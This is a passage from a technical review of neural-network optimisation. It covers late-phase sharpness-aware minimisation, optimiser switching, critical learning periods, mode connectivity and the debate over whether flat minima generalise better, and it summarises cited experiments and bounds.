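‖H‖_F²(1 + ρ²γ‖H‖_F²/B) ≤ B/(η²γ).

Setting ρ = 0 gives the limit for SGD. The factor in brackets comes from SAM's uphill move, which multiplies the expected loss by at least this much because the uphill gradient is noisy and the noise is strongest in steep directions. The downhill step then multiplies the raised loss as in the derivation for SGD.

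For example, take γ = B = 1, η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.05. The upper limit on the norm ‖H‖_F is then 10 for SGD and about 9.1 for SAM. A minimum with a norm of 9.5 can satisfy the limit for SGD but not the one for SAM, and under SAM the expected loss grows by at least 11% per step.

In the two-weight example with two data points and a batch size of one, SGD can stay at a minimum with sharpness 9.5, because its exact limit is 10. The exact limit for the version of SAM in the theorem is about 7.0, so its expected squared error at this minimum grows about 2.5-fold per step. The general bound is looser because its derivation leaves out how much the average uphill gradient adds to the loss.

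The bound also implies that SAM makes a bigger difference at a low learning rate, because the ratio of SAM's limit to SGD's depends only on ρ/η. SAM's limit is 9% lower than SGD's at ρ/η = 0.5, as in the example, and 72% lower at ρ = 0.05 and η = 0.004, the values in the final epochs of the WideResNet runs. This could help explain why so few epochs of SAM are enough, although the ρ in the theorem is not quite the ρ used in practice.

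A stricter limit on sharpness forces the weights to move only if the minimum SGD found is sharper than that limit. Zhou and colleagues rely on Wu, Wang and Su's finding that SGD tends to end close to its own limit. The evidence for this was strongest in VGG-16 and VGG-19. Zhou and colleagues then tested their account by switching to SAM after SGD had converged and averaging the training loss over 100 runs. The loss first rose exponentially and then gradually fell, as their account predicts.

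### Staying in the valley

Zhou and colleagues argue that the weights do not cross a ridge into another valley as the loss rises, because the walls of the valley become less curved higher up. Suppose a single weight is in a valley with curvature 25 within 0.01 of the bottom, and beyond that the walls have a constant slope of 0.25. At η = 0.1, gradient descent is stable only up to a curvature of 20, so the bottom is too sharp for it. If the valley were exactly quadratic, each step would multiply the weight's distance from the bottom by −1.5, and the weight would eventually leave a valley of any width. With straight walls, no step can be longer than 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.025, so a weight that starts within 0.025 of the bottom stays within that distance. The same holds for SAM, because the slope is at most 0.25 wherever its uphill move ends.

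Zhou and colleagues' proof for a single weight generalises this example. With one weight, the bottom of the valley is a single point, so there is no flatter minimum to move to, and the weight in the example keeps jumping from side to side. The proof therefore shows how instability can stay contained, but not how it leads to a better solution.

In real networks, they found no ridge in the training loss along the straight line between the SGD solution and the solution after switching to SAM. The curvature along this line increases steadily towards the SGD solution. Andriushchenko and Flammarion had likewise found that late SAM ended in the same basin as the SGD network it started from. Switching to SAM thus moves the network within a valley that earlier training had already determined, so early training may still strongly influence the final solution.

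### Converging to the new minimum

To show that SAM converges quickly, Zhou and colleagues prove that the expected loss after t steps is at most

(1 − ημ/2)^t × the starting loss,

where μ is a constant such that the squared length of the gradient is always at least 2μ times the loss. If ημ is 0.01, for example, the loss falls tenfold in about 460 steps, or a little over one epoch on CIFAR-10.

This convergence result cannot hold in the region that SAM escapes, because its assumptions guarantee that the expected loss shrinks from every starting point. If they held around the minimum that SGD found, SAM would converge back to it instead of leaving. The two theorems are consistent only if the convergence result applies to the flatter part of the valley that SAM reaches after escaping. No theorem covers the whole path from one minimum to the other.

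The convergence theorem also requires ρ to be less than η/24. In the last epochs of the WideResNet runs, ρ was more than twelve times larger than η.

### The SAM of the theorems and the SAM of practice

In practice, SAM divides the gradient by its length before moving the weights uphill, so the move always has length ρ. The theorems leave out this division, so the move is ρ times the gradient and shrinks to zero as the weights approach a perfect fit.

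Si and Yun (2023), in *Practical Sharpness-Aware Minimization Cannot Converge All the Way to Optima*, compared SAM with and without the division on the loss (uv − 1)², which has the same minima as the two-weight example. The version without the division stopped at a nearby minimum, much as gradient descent does. The practical version, which includes the division, moved along the curve of minima towards (1, 1), the flattest one. They also prove that with random batches, practical SAM can in general only come within some distance of a minimum, with an error that grows with ρ².

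Practical SAM can therefore find flatter minima without any escape. In the two-weight example, each step shrinks u² − v² by a factor of about 1 − 2ηρ². At η = 0.01 and ρ = 0.05, halving this difference takes roughly 14,000 steps. At η = 0.004, it takes about 35,000 steps, or perhaps 3,500 with the momentum of 0.9 that Zhou and colleagues used. Five epochs are about 2,000 steps, so this drift might contribute to their results.

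The division is probably not the whole explanation. Zhou and colleagues repeated the experiment with SAM without the division, and both the gap in test performance and the sharpness again fell steeply after a late switch. Another variant, which adapts the displacement to the scale of the weights, gave similar results. The theorems also assume squared loss, whereas the main experiments used standard classification training, but a check with squared loss showed the same trends. The theorems still differ from the experiments in leaving out momentum and in bounding the Frobenius norm of the Hessian rather than its largest eigenvalue, which the experiments measured.

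The evidence that late SAM reaches flatter solutions is therefore stronger than the evidence for how it does so. The result held in several networks and with several versions of the algorithm. The initial rise in loss supports an escape, but the proofs cover separate, simplified parts of the process.

### Adversarial training at the end

Besides sharpness, Zhou and colleagues tested whether late training can change a classifier's robustness to adversarial examples. These are images altered so slightly that a person would hardly notice, yet the classifier can mislabel them. Adversarial training generates such images during training and teaches the network to classify them correctly. In these experiments, no pixel could change by more than 4/255 of its full range.

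The networks trained on ordinary images until epoch 180 and then switched to adversarial training. Their error on adversarial examples fell sharply, to the level of networks trained adversarially throughout, while their error on ordinary images rose slightly at the switch. When Zhou and colleagues varied the switching epoch, even a small share of adversarial training at the end gave about the same robustness as using it for the whole run. The results are averages over five runs.

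This is good evidence that a network can acquire robustness late in training, but weaker evidence about implicit bias, because adversarial training changes the data and therefore the training loss. A network that fits ordinary images perfectly may have a high loss on the altered ones, so the gradient pushes it directly towards robustness. SAM is a less clear case because, although its objective also differs from SGD's, a network that fits every example under squared loss has zero gradient under both.

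### Switching from Adam to SGD

Other pairs of optimisers do not always give the same result. In *Improving Generalization Performance by Switching from Adam to SGD*, Keskar and Socher (2017) wanted to combine Adam's fast early progress with SGD's better test accuracy. They trained a DenseNet, in which each layer receives the outputs of all earlier layers in its block, on CIFAR-10. The test error was about 5% with SGD and about 7% with Adam.

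When the optimiser was switched from Adam to SGD after 10 epochs, the network's test accuracy closely followed that of a full SGD run. When the switch came after 80 epochs, the test error was still about 6.5%, so SGD had closed only a quarter of the gap. The optimiser used earlier had a lasting effect in this experiment, even though SGD still had at least 120 epochs to run, too many for the switch to count as late by Zhou and colleagues' standards.

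Stability does not obviously explain this. Adam has no fixed limit on the ordinary sharpness, but if it had led the weights to a region too sharp for SGD at a learning rate of 0.1, switching to SGD should have made them leave that region. Either the region was already flat enough for SGD, or leaving it was not enough to recover SGD's accuracy.

Part of the problem may have been that Adam's effective learning rates can become very small for some weights. When Keskar and Socher prevented them from falling below SGD's learning rate, the test error dropped to about 6% without switching optimisers. Capping the largest rates had no noticeable effect.

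The SWATS method automates the switch from Adam to SGD. At each Adam step, it estimates the learning rate SGD would need to make comparable progress, and it switches once this estimate settles. SWATS closed the generalisation gap between Adam and SGD on most of the tasks tested.

This result agrees with that of Tsilivis and colleagues, who switched to coordinate descent late in training and did not get the benefit of using it throughout. A late switch to SAM may work because SAM makes the current minimum unstable and a flatter one lies in the same valley. If the better solution is in another valley, a late change of optimiser is less likely to reach it. Neither experiment tested this explanation directly.

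### Second-order steps at the end

Near a minimum, an optimiser that uses the curvature of the loss can take much better steps than one that uses only the slope. In *Late-Phase Second-Order Training* (2022), Tatzel, Hennig and Schneider tested whether this helps at the end of ordinary training. Their Hessian-free optimiser builds a quadratic approximation of the loss at each step and approximately minimises it. It never stores the Hessian, but each step still takes far more computation than an SGD step.

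In one experiment, training resumed from each of ten checkpoints of an SGD run, using either SGD or the Hessian-free method. Each continuation lasted 10% of the original training time, so the Hessian-free method gained no advantage from doing more computation per step. SGD was clearly better when training resumed from the first checkpoint, but the Hessian-free method reached lower training loss and higher test accuracy from checkpoints near the end of the run.

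A second experiment started from the last checkpoint and included runs that lowered SGD's learning rate. Lowering the rate makes the comparison stricter than one against SGD at a constant rate. It also makes this a study of the end of the schedule, since the training loss on CIFAR-100 was still above 1.

The results depended on the task. On CIFAR-100, SGD with a cosine decay of the learning rate to zero had the lowest training loss, but the Hessian-free method had significantly better test accuracy with batches of 2,048 images or more. On CIFAR-10, with a different network, SGD with the cosine decay had the best test accuracy. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, the Hessian-free method did not perform well, and continuing with SGD lowered the training loss without improving test accuracy.

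On CIFAR-100, every change of method beat SGD at its original learning rate. A late change of optimiser can therefore look better than it is when compared with continuing at a constant rate. Holding the learning rate fixed allowed Zhou and colleagues to attribute the fall in sharpness to SAM, but their comparison with SGD cannot show how switching to SAM late would compare with cutting the learning rate late.

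### Late SAM and late Muon in 2026

*Temperon* (Mastromichalakis, 2026) repeated the SAM experiment on four image datasets with a residual network of 27.6 million weights. The runs lasted 100 epochs and used SAM for the last 57. The SAM phase was much longer than the few epochs in Zhou and colleagues' strongest result, and it included most of the period in which the learning rate falls.

The study also combined SAM with Muon. These runs used plain SGD for the first 43 epochs, then Muon with SAM's displaced gradient for the rest. The table gives test accuracy in per cent, with standard deviations over five seeds. Tiny ImageNet is a reduced, 200-class version of ImageNet.

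| Dataset | SGD, then SAM | SAM throughout | SGD, then Muon with SAM | Muon with SAM throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 96.88 ± 0.06 | 96.68 ± 0.05 | 96.95 ± 0.08 | 96.94 ± 0.08 |
| CIFAR-100 | 82.34 ± 0.11 | 82.32 ± 0.31 | 82.95 ± 0.34 | 82.92 ± 0.21 |
| SVHN | 97.98 ± 0.05 | 97.98 ± 0.04 | 98.07 ± 0.05 | 98.04 ± 0.03 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 70.20 ± 0.28 | 70.27 ± 0.32 | – | 68.38 ± 0.19 |

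Late SAM matched full SAM on three datasets and beat it by 0.2 points on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, SAM applied periodically throughout training reached only 81.83%, although its budget was at least as large. These results support the claim that SAM is unnecessary in the first 43% of training, but the experiments did not test whether five epochs would have been enough.

The runs with Muon extend the finding to another pair of optimisers. On the three datasets where Mastromichalakis tried it, SGD followed by Muon with SAM was as accurate as Muon with SAM throughout training. Replacing Muon with SGD in the second stage, while keeping SAM and the first stage the same, lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 82.95% to 82.10%.

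However, a short final stage with Muon was not enough to gain its benefit. Switching at epoch 80 gave 82.49% accuracy on CIFAR-100, significantly below the 82.92% of the full run and about the same as SAM without Muon. The late optimiser also has to suit the task. On Tiny ImageNet, Muon with SAM throughout was almost two points worse than SAM alone, so the two-stage recipe there used SGD with SAM in its second stage.

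## Evidence that early training decides the result

Applying SAM late in training, after the training loss has become low, can change sharpness and test error within a few epochs, but other experiments suggest that little can change by then. In these experiments, a change made in the first quarter of training affects the final network, and the same change made later has much less effect. In most of them, the learning rate has also fallen by the time the loss is low, which makes the results harder to interpret.

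### Weight decay and data augmentation

In *Time Matters in Regularizing Deep Networks*, Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019) trained two image classifiers, ResNet-18 and All-CNN, on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs. They switched weight decay or data augmentation (random crops and flips) on or off partway through. For ResNet-18, the learning rate started at 0.1 and fell by 3% every epoch.

Networks that used either technique for only the first 100 epochs predicted new data as well as networks that used it throughout, with a test error of about 5%. Starting either technique late gave little benefit. When weight decay began at epoch 50, ResNet-18 ended with a test error of 7%, although for the last 150 epochs it was minimising the same objective as the network that reached 5%. The results were similar on CIFAR-100, in networks without batch normalisation layers, and with a learning rate that fell in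 steps.

Fifty epochs of data augmentation had about the same effect at any point in the run, whereas weight decay needed to come early.

The weight norm changed after each switch, so even the late changes moved the weights. Networks that dropped weight decay at epoch 75 or later ended at different points in roughly the same area, with the same accuracy, while networks that dropped it at epoch 25 or 50 ended in other areas.

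Golatkar and colleagues also measured curvature by the trace of the Fisher information matrix. This is the average squared length of the gradient, with labels drawn at random from the network's own predictions, and it approximates the trace of the Hessian. Among ResNet-18 networks with 100% training accuracy, the final Fisher trace had a correlation of 0.29 with test accuracy, which was not statistically significant, while the highest value during training had a correlation of 0.92. Networks could therefore end at minima with different curvature without a matching difference in test accuracy.

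The falling learning rate could explain part of this more simply. Each step of weight decay shrinks the weights by a fraction ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ is the decay strength, so the total effect depends on λ times the sum of the learning rates. About 78% of that sum comes from the first 50 epochs and under 5% from those after epoch 100. The table compares this accumulated decay, including the roughly tenfold boost from momentum, with ResNet-18's gain from using weight decay for only 50 epochs instead of not at all.

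| Epochs with weight decay | Accumulated decay | Gain in test accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0–50 | 5.1 | 1.92 |
| 25–75 | 2.4 | 1.39 |
| 50–100 | 1.1 | 0.24 |

The gain falls along with the accumulated decay, so late weight decay may fail partly because too little of it accumulates. This is probably not the only reason, because the decay from epoch 50 to the end of the run still brought almost no benefit. It totals 1.4, enough to shrink the weights fourfold if the gradient did not counteract it. A constant learning rate would remove the confound, but the one Golatkar and colleagues tried, 0.001, nearly doubled the test error, and they called the result inconclusive.

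### Critical learning periods

Defects in the training data also do more damage early in training than much later. In *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017) blurred CIFAR-10 images by shrinking them to 8 × 8 pixels and enlarging them again. After training on blurred images, every network trained for another 160 epochs on clear ones. If the blurring lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs, the final error rose by up to a factor of three. When the blurring lasted only 40 epochs, it did the most damage if it began around epoch 30, and little or none if it began much later.

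Turning the images upside down or shuffling the labels did no lasting harm, and replacing the images with pure noise did less harm than blurring them. Achille and colleagues suggest that training on blurred images fits the network to a world without fine detail, while noise gives it no information about natural images. The critical period also appeared with Adam and with a constant learning rate, though it lasted longer with the constant rate. A falling learning rate therefore cannot fully explain it. Because blurring changes the data, the experiment is weaker evidence about the choice of optimiser than the weight-decay results are.

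In *One Period to Rule Them All*, Fukase, Gama and colleagues (2025) tried to locate the end of the critical period. They trained a ResNet32 on CIFAR-10 with three randomly altered copies of each image per epoch, and cut this to one copy at a different epoch in each of 200 runs. Runs that made the cut after epoch 24 lost little accuracy. To find this point within a single run, they tracked the angle between the current and initial weights, and stopped the extra augmentation once the angle's growth rate fell below a set threshold. With a ResNet50, this rule changed accuracy by between −0.3 and +1.0 points on four datasets, but lowered it by 2.4 points on CIFAR-100.

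They also found a large effect at the end of training. After the critical period, they trained some networks on only 1% of the data per epoch. Restoring the full augmented data for the last epoch raised accuracy by up to 2 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 points on CIFAR-100. The last epoch may mostly have repaired damage from the 1% stage, but accuracy could clearly still change.

Early training also affects the result of fine-tuning. *Early Period of Training Impacts Adaptation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Liu and Gurevych, 2024) describes fine-tuning an image transformer by training only its top layers at first, then training lower ones as well. With the best timing, this raised accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of image by 2.7 points on one benchmark and 4.3 on another. Starting to train the lower layers too late made the results worse.

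### A large learning rate at the start

Networks trained with a small learning rate from the start often fit the training data faster but predict new data worse. Li, Wei and Ma (2019), in *Towards Explaining the Regularization Effect of Initial Large Learning Rate*, attribute this to the order in which a network learns different patterns. Suppose some images contain both an ordinary picture and a small patch that also reveals the label. A network that learns the patch first soon classifies these images correctly. These images then contribute almost no gradient, so the network learns little from the pictures in them.

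One experiment tested the effect of the learning rate on CIFAR-10. About 64% of the training images had both a picture and a patch, 16% had only a patch and 20% had only a picture. With a small learning rate, the network learned the patches almost at once and reached 70% accuracy on unpatched images, compared with about 83% when it trained on the full dataset without patches. With a large rate, the network did not learn the patches until the rate fell at epoch 30.

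Li, Wei and Ma also prove a version of this for a two-layer network trained with Gaussian noise added to the gradient. The noise at a large learning rate disrupts the precise weights needed for the patch-like pattern, so the network learns the other pattern from every example that contains it. The cut in the learning rate is still necessary in both the proof and the experiments. In an ordinary CIFAR-10 run, the early phase determined what the network with the large initial rate could gain from cutting the rate, but that network was behind until the first cut at epoch 60 and moved ahead only afterwards.

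A large early learning rate also limits curvature. Jastrzębski, Szymczak and colleagues (2020), in *The Break-Even Point on Optimization Trajectories of Deep Neural Networks*, define the break-even point as the first moment when SGD is about to become unstable along the steepest direction. In a small convolutional network, sharpness peaked at 26 with a learning rate of 0.1 and at 211 with a rate of 0.01, close to gradient descent's stability limits of 20 and 200. The peak came early, at about 60% training accuracy.

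One conjecture is that the learning rate and batch size used early in training control the curvature of the loss for the rest of training. Comparing runs that each keep a different learning rate throughout cannot test this, because any difference in curvature could come from the early rate or from a limit that the rate sets at every step. When the learning rate was cut mid-run, the sharpness rose to the new limit in Cohen, Kaur and colleagues' full-gradient run. In Andreyev and Beneventano's small-batch runs, it stopped short of its usual level for the new rate, so some effect of the early rate can persist.

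*Catastrophic Fisher Explosion* (Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues, 2020) gives stronger evidence because it tests an intervention. It trained networks at learning rates 10 to 30 times smaller than the best one, with and without a penalty on the Fisher trace. For a VGG-11 on CIFAR-100, test accuracy was 45.9% at the best rate, 36.9% at the low rate, and 49.9% at the low rate with the penalty. The penalty closed the gap only if it started early. Because the penalty targets curvature directly, this is some evidence against the idea that the optimiser can freely set flatness late in training.

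The two Fisher results seem to conflict. A high early Fisher trace accompanied poor accuracy in these networks, but good accuracy in those of Golatkar and colleagues. Batch normalisation may explain the difference, because it makes a network's output nearly independent of the size of its weights. Halving the weights then doubles the gradient and quadruples the Fisher trace without changing any prediction, so weight decay can raise the trace by shrinking the weights. An early peak in the Fisher trace is therefore not, by itself, a reliable sign of a good or bad run.

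### When two runs end in the same valley

A direct way to ask when training settles on a region is to copy a partly trained network, finish training each copy separately, and compare the results. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, did this with two copies that saw the data in different random orders, with different random augmentation. They then tested the networks along the straight line between the two sets of final weights,

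θ(a) = aθ₁ + (1 − a)θ₂, for a between 0 and 1.

The error barrier is the highest error on this line minus the average error of its two ends. They tested 30 values of a and treated a barrier below 2 percentage points as zero.

This test is stricter than checking whether two solutions belong to the same connected set of minima. In the two-weight example, (4, 0.25) and (1, 1) lie on the same curve of perfect fits, but the midpoint between them is (2.5, 0.625), where uv is 1.56 and the loss is 0.16. These two minima are therefore in different valleys, because a valley is defined as a region that straight lines can cross without a rise in loss.

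When the copies separated at initialisation, the error along the line between them rose to the level of random guessing in every network except a small one for MNIST. When they separated a little later, the error no longer rose.

| Network | Dataset | Share of training before the barrier disappears |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | 1.5% |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | 3% |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet | 16% |
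| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 20% |

Copies that separate later also have less time to move apart, which could by itself remove the barrier. To test this, Frankle and colleagues restarted the learning-rate schedule after copying the CIFAR-10 networks and gave each copy a full-length run. The barriers were the same as without the restart. The ImageNet figures are less firm because they refer to test error. With training error, the barrier disappeared later for ResNet-50 and remained throughout the tested range for Inception-v3.

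Both copies used the same optimiser and objective, so the experiment shows only that ordinary batch noise does not move a network to another valley after this point. A different optimiser, a new penalty or a higher learning rate might still do so.

### How long a run remembers its starting point

If early training decides the result, its effects must last until the end of training. In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) tested how long one early influence, the scale of the initial random weights, lasts in a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10. They varied the scale 25-fold and measured the difference in test accuracy between the best and worst scales.

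With SGD at a peak learning rate of 0.001 and a batch size of 128, every network reached at least 99.5% training accuracy, but test accuracy ranged from 58.6% to 85.0%. Extending training from 300 to 5,000 epochs barely changed this spread. At the same learning rate, the spread was 4.3 points with Adam, 4.7 with AdamW and 4.0 with Muon. The comparison is unfair to SGD, because 0.001 is a very low learning rate for it. With a standard recipe (a learning rate of 0.1, momentum, weight decay and augmentation), SGD's spread fell to zero and its accuracy rose to 94.2%.

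Das and colleagues propose that forgetting depends on one of three sums over the training steps, according to what causes it:

- for gradient noise, the sum of η² divided by the batch size;
- for weight decay, λ times the sum of η;
- for adaptive steps such as Adam's, the sum of η.

The first sum explains why the 5,000 epochs made no difference. They add up to only about 0.012, whereas 300 epochs at η = 0.01 with batches of 16 add up to 4.7, and there the spread fell from 22.8 to 9.7 points. (These figures ignore the fall in the learning rate during each run.)

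The two-weight example illustrates the second sum. Gradient descent with tiny steps preserves u² − v², but adding weight decay multiplies it by e^−2A, where A is the accumulated decay. An accumulated decay of 0.5 leaves 37% of the starting value, and 2.3 leaves 1%. In the ResNet-9, after accounting for the falling learning rate, an accumulated decay of about 0.5 left a spread of 17.4 points, and about 2.3 reduced it to less than 1 point.

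Golatkar and colleagues' runs fall on both sides of that range. Weight decay accumulated 5.1 over the first 50 epochs, enough by this measure to erase the starting scale, but only 0.3 from epoch 100 to the end, which is too little. If the threshold applies to their networks, late weight decay would fail even if the network were still fully able to change.

These sums are guides based on simple models, and the initial scale is only one property of the starting weights that a run could preserve. In the two-weight example, the idealised Adam loses the starting value of u² − v² but preserves that of u − v.

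Other theory shows how early steps can leave a lasting mark without fixing the result. Sanyal, Jacobs and Burkholz (2026), in *Mind the Drift*, study diagonal linear networks, in which each coefficient βⱼ of a linear model is a product uⱼvⱼ. Let z be the learning rate times the gradient with respect to one coefficient. As in the two-weight example, each step of gradient descent multiplies that coefficient's u² − v² by 1 − z². Two sums over the whole run then describe how the path differs from that of gradient descent with tiny steps:

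Gain = −Σ log|1 − z²|,

Drift = Σ (log|(1 + z)/(1 − z)| − 2z).

Their Drift is a different quantity from the slow drift along the minimiser set. Building on a theorem by Even and others, they show that if training converges to a perfect fit, it reaches the one that minimises

ψ(β) + ½ Σ Driftⱼβⱼ.

Here ψ is a penalty whose shape depends on the initial scale and the Gain. Every step affects which solution training reaches, but steps with large gradients affect it far more. A step with z = 0.5 adds about 29 times as much Gain as a step with z = 0.1, and about 147 times as much Drift. Gradients are usually largest early in training, so the early steps often have the most influence.

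The edge of stability is an exception because when z alternates in sign, successive contributions to the Drift cancel, while those to the Gain still add up. In one test with a sparse true answer, Sanyal and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.35 for 500 epochs and 0.05 for the remaining 9,500. Lowering the rate helped training converge, but gradient descent still did not recover the sparse answer accurately. In a small image transformer trained with Muon, Drift also plateaued early while Gain kept growing. Sanyal and colleagues regard this as only suggestive, because the theory does not cover Muon or transformers.

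### Early training picks the valley, late training picks the point

The two sets of results can be reconciled if early training selects a valley and late training selects a point within it. Berariu, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *A study on the plasticity of neural networks*, describe a similar hypothesis, in which training first explores and then refines the solution in the region where it has settled. This account fits well with Zhou and colleagues' finding that late SAM stays in SGD's valley, and with the early disappearance of the error barrier. It could also explain why Keskar and Socher recovered SGD's accuracy when they switched from Adam to SGD after 10 epochs but not after 80.

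The timing fits less well with the idea that early training decides the result by choosing the valley. The barrier disappeared after about 5 epochs in ResNet-20 and 3 in VGG-16, yet weight decay that began at epoch 25 still raised ResNet-18's accuracy by 1.39 points. Unless ResNet-18 settles much later, weight decay must either move the weights to a better point within the valley or carry them out of it. If it moves them within the valley, "early" interventions also act by choosing the point. If it carries them out, the valley is not yet fixed when batch noise stops changing it.

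Networks in different valleys can still have similar accuracy. In Frankle and colleagues' experiments, copies of a network trained separately from initialisation ended in different valleys, but ResNet-20's test accuracy varied by only about 0.1 percentage points between initialisations. The account can explain the critical periods only if a poor early recipe leads to a worse kind of valley, not just a different one.

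Some early damage is also reversible. Berariu and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on half of CIFAR-10 before training it on the whole dataset. Even 5 to 10 epochs on the half lowered its final accuracy, but a learning rate ten times higher in the second stage recovered much of the lost accuracy. Damian and colleagues found that label noise likewise helped a network recover after it had first learned random labels. Either these networks moved to a different valley late in training or they found much better points in the same one. In either case, late training has more influence than the critical-period experiments suggest.

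### Why weight decay and SAM may differ in timing

Weight decay weakens as the learning rate falls, and its shrinkage per step is 25 times smaller at η = 0.004 than at η = 0.1. But SAM differs more from SGD at a low learning rate, according to Zhou and colleagues' stability bound. A schedule that lowers the learning rate during training can therefore make weight decay appear to matter mainly early and SAM mainly late.

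SAM and weight decay need different amounts of time to take effect. SAM can make the current minimum unstable, and the weights then leave it within a few steps. In a network with batch normalisation, weight decay works mainly by raising the effective learning rate, η/‖θ‖², which strengthens the gradient noise. Golatkar and colleagues found that the average effective rate over the first 100 epochs had a correlation of 0.96 with test accuracy, compared with 0.85 for the average over the last 100. The difference is modest, and the two averages are closely related.

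The Fisher penalty's failure when it starts late is harder to explain, because the penalty targets curvature, as SAM does. One possible reason is that its gradient shrinks once a classifier is confident. For a linear classifier with input x and predicted probability p, the Fisher trace is p(1 − p)‖x‖², which is close to zero when p is near 1. Practical SAM, by contrast, always moves a distance ρ uphill, however small the gradient. The shrinking gradient cannot be the full explanation, since SAM without the fixed distance also worked when it started late. The penalty runs also used very low learning rates, so the weights could not move far.

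### An experiment to separate the accounts

A useful experiment would train at a constant high learning rate, save checkpoints throughout, and start several branches from each one. One branch would add weight decay, another would use SAM, a third would change the optimiser, and a control would continue unchanged. Branches with weight decay would run until they had accumulated the same amount of decay, whatever epoch they started from. The learning rate would then fall in the same way in every branch, and the branches would be compared at equal training loss, with controls of the same total length.

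Weight decay should help as much from a late checkpoint as from an early one if the schedule explains the critical period, but late weight decay should fail even at the full amount if the network loses its ability to benefit. Measuring the error barrier between each branch and its control would test the valley account. This account predicts that late gains come without a barrier, and that changes whose early benefit depends on reaching another valley stop working once the valley is fixed. A late branch that improved accuracy but was separated from its control by a barrier would be direct evidence against this account.

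## Whether flatter minima generalise better

Label noise, SAM and large learning rates can each lead a network to a flatter solution. This matters for prediction only if flatter solutions do better on new data. Most of the evidence comes from networks at the end of training, so "late phase" here means the period when the training loss is already low, whatever the learning rate.

The debate often mixes three claims that need different evidence.

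| Claim | Evidence that can test it |
|---|---|
| An optimiser lowers sharpness | Proofs about stability and drift; sharpness measured in runs that differ only in the optimiser |
| Lower sharpness causes better test accuracy | Experiments that change sharpness and hold other influences on accuracy fixed; correlations are weaker evidence |
| Lower sharpness makes a network robust to changes in its weights | The loss after someone disturbs, rounds or retrains the weights |

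Zhou and colleagues' switching experiments are good evidence that SAM lowers sharpness, and Gatmiry and colleagues prove that label noise does so in a class of two-layer networks. Neither result establishes that lower sharpness improves accuracy.

### Why flatness might help

Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber argued in 1997 that flat minima generalise better. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) quotes their definition of a flat minimum as "a large connected region in weight space where the error ...".

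The argument that flatter minima generalise better starts from how precisely the weights must be written down. If the loss may rise by at most ε, the weights can be off by √(2ε/λ) along a direction with curvature λ. A hundredfold increase in curvature cuts this tolerance tenfold, so the position along that direction needs one more decimal digit. According to the minimum description length principle, models with shorter descriptions generalise better, so flat minima, which need fewer digits, should too.

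A second argument is geometric. The loss curve on new data differs slightly from the training curve. Suppose it is the same curve shifted sideways by s. A weight at the bottom of the training curve then has an excess loss of ½λs² on new data, where λ is the curvature, so the excess is larger at a sharper minimum.

This argument assumes that the shift is equally large at every minimum. If we measure the weight in units ten times smaller, its curvature falls a hundredfold, but the shift grows tenfold, so the excess loss stays the same. So curvature alone cannot determine the loss on new data.

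### Large batches and sharp minima

The hypothesis became prominent through a study of batch size. In *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*, Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016) trained six networks with Adam, using batches of either 256 examples or 10% of the training set. They trained each network at each batch size from five random starting points until the loss stopped improving.

They measured sharpness as

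100 × (highest loss in the box − L(θ)) / (1 + L(θ)),

where the box lets each weight θᵢ change by up to 0.001 × (|θᵢ| + 1). The table gives average test accuracy in per cent and average sharpness. TIMIT is a dataset of recorded speech.

| Network | Accuracy, small batch | Accuracy, large batch | Sharpness, small batch | Sharpness, large batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 98.03 | 97.81 | 1.2 | 205 |
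| Fully connected, TIMIT | 64.02 | 59.45 | 1.4 | 311 |
| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 80.04 | 77.26 | 28.6 | 707 |
| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 89.24 | 87.26 | 8.7 | 925 |
| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 49.58 | 46.45 | 29.9 | 259 |
| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 63.08 | 57.81 | 12.8 | 422 |

Large-batch training gave lower test accuracy than small-batch training in every network, and its sharpness was about 9 to 220 times higher. Keskar and colleagues concluded that gradient noise drives small-batch training out of sharp minima, and that large batches have too little noise to do this.

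They also tested when the small batches were needed. They trained a network with small batches for 100 epochs, saved a copy after each epoch, and then trained each copy with large batches for another 100 epochs. Copies that switched after only a few epochs ended up sharp and inaccurate, while later switches produced flatter, more accurate networks. This fits the account in which early training determines which valley the network ends up in, since a long run with large batches did not undo the benefit of the small ones.

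One of their own results weakens the causal claim. When they added random flips, rotations and shifts to the training images, the deep CIFAR-10 network reached 90.26% accuracy with large batches and 89.82% with small ones. The large-batch network still had a sharpness of 469, over 50 times that of the small-batch network in the table, which was slightly less accurate. Large-batch training can therefore match the accuracy of small-batch training even when its solution remains sharp.

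Larger batches also mean fewer updates per epoch. On CIFAR-10, an epoch has about 195 updates with batches of 256 but 10 with batches of 5,000. Hoffer, Hubara and Soudry argued in *Train longer, generalize better* (2017) that the smaller number of updates explains the accuracy gap. According to the survey *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021), they closed the gap completely by adjusting the number of updates. The survey also cites Goyal and colleagues, who raised the learning rate in proportion to the batch size, added a warmup, and trained on ImageNet with batches of 8,192 without losing accuracy.

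These results show that large batches do not necessarily reduce accuracy. They do not show whether sharpness caused the original gap, because a higher learning rate or a longer run can also lower sharpness.

### Rescaling the weights

Dinh and colleagues showed that sharpness can change while a network's predictions stay the same. A ReLU neuron outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise, so multiplying its input by 10 multiplies its output by 10. In a two-layer ReLU network without bias terms, multiplying every first-layer weight by 10 and dividing every second-layer weight by 10 therefore leaves the network's output unchanged for every input.

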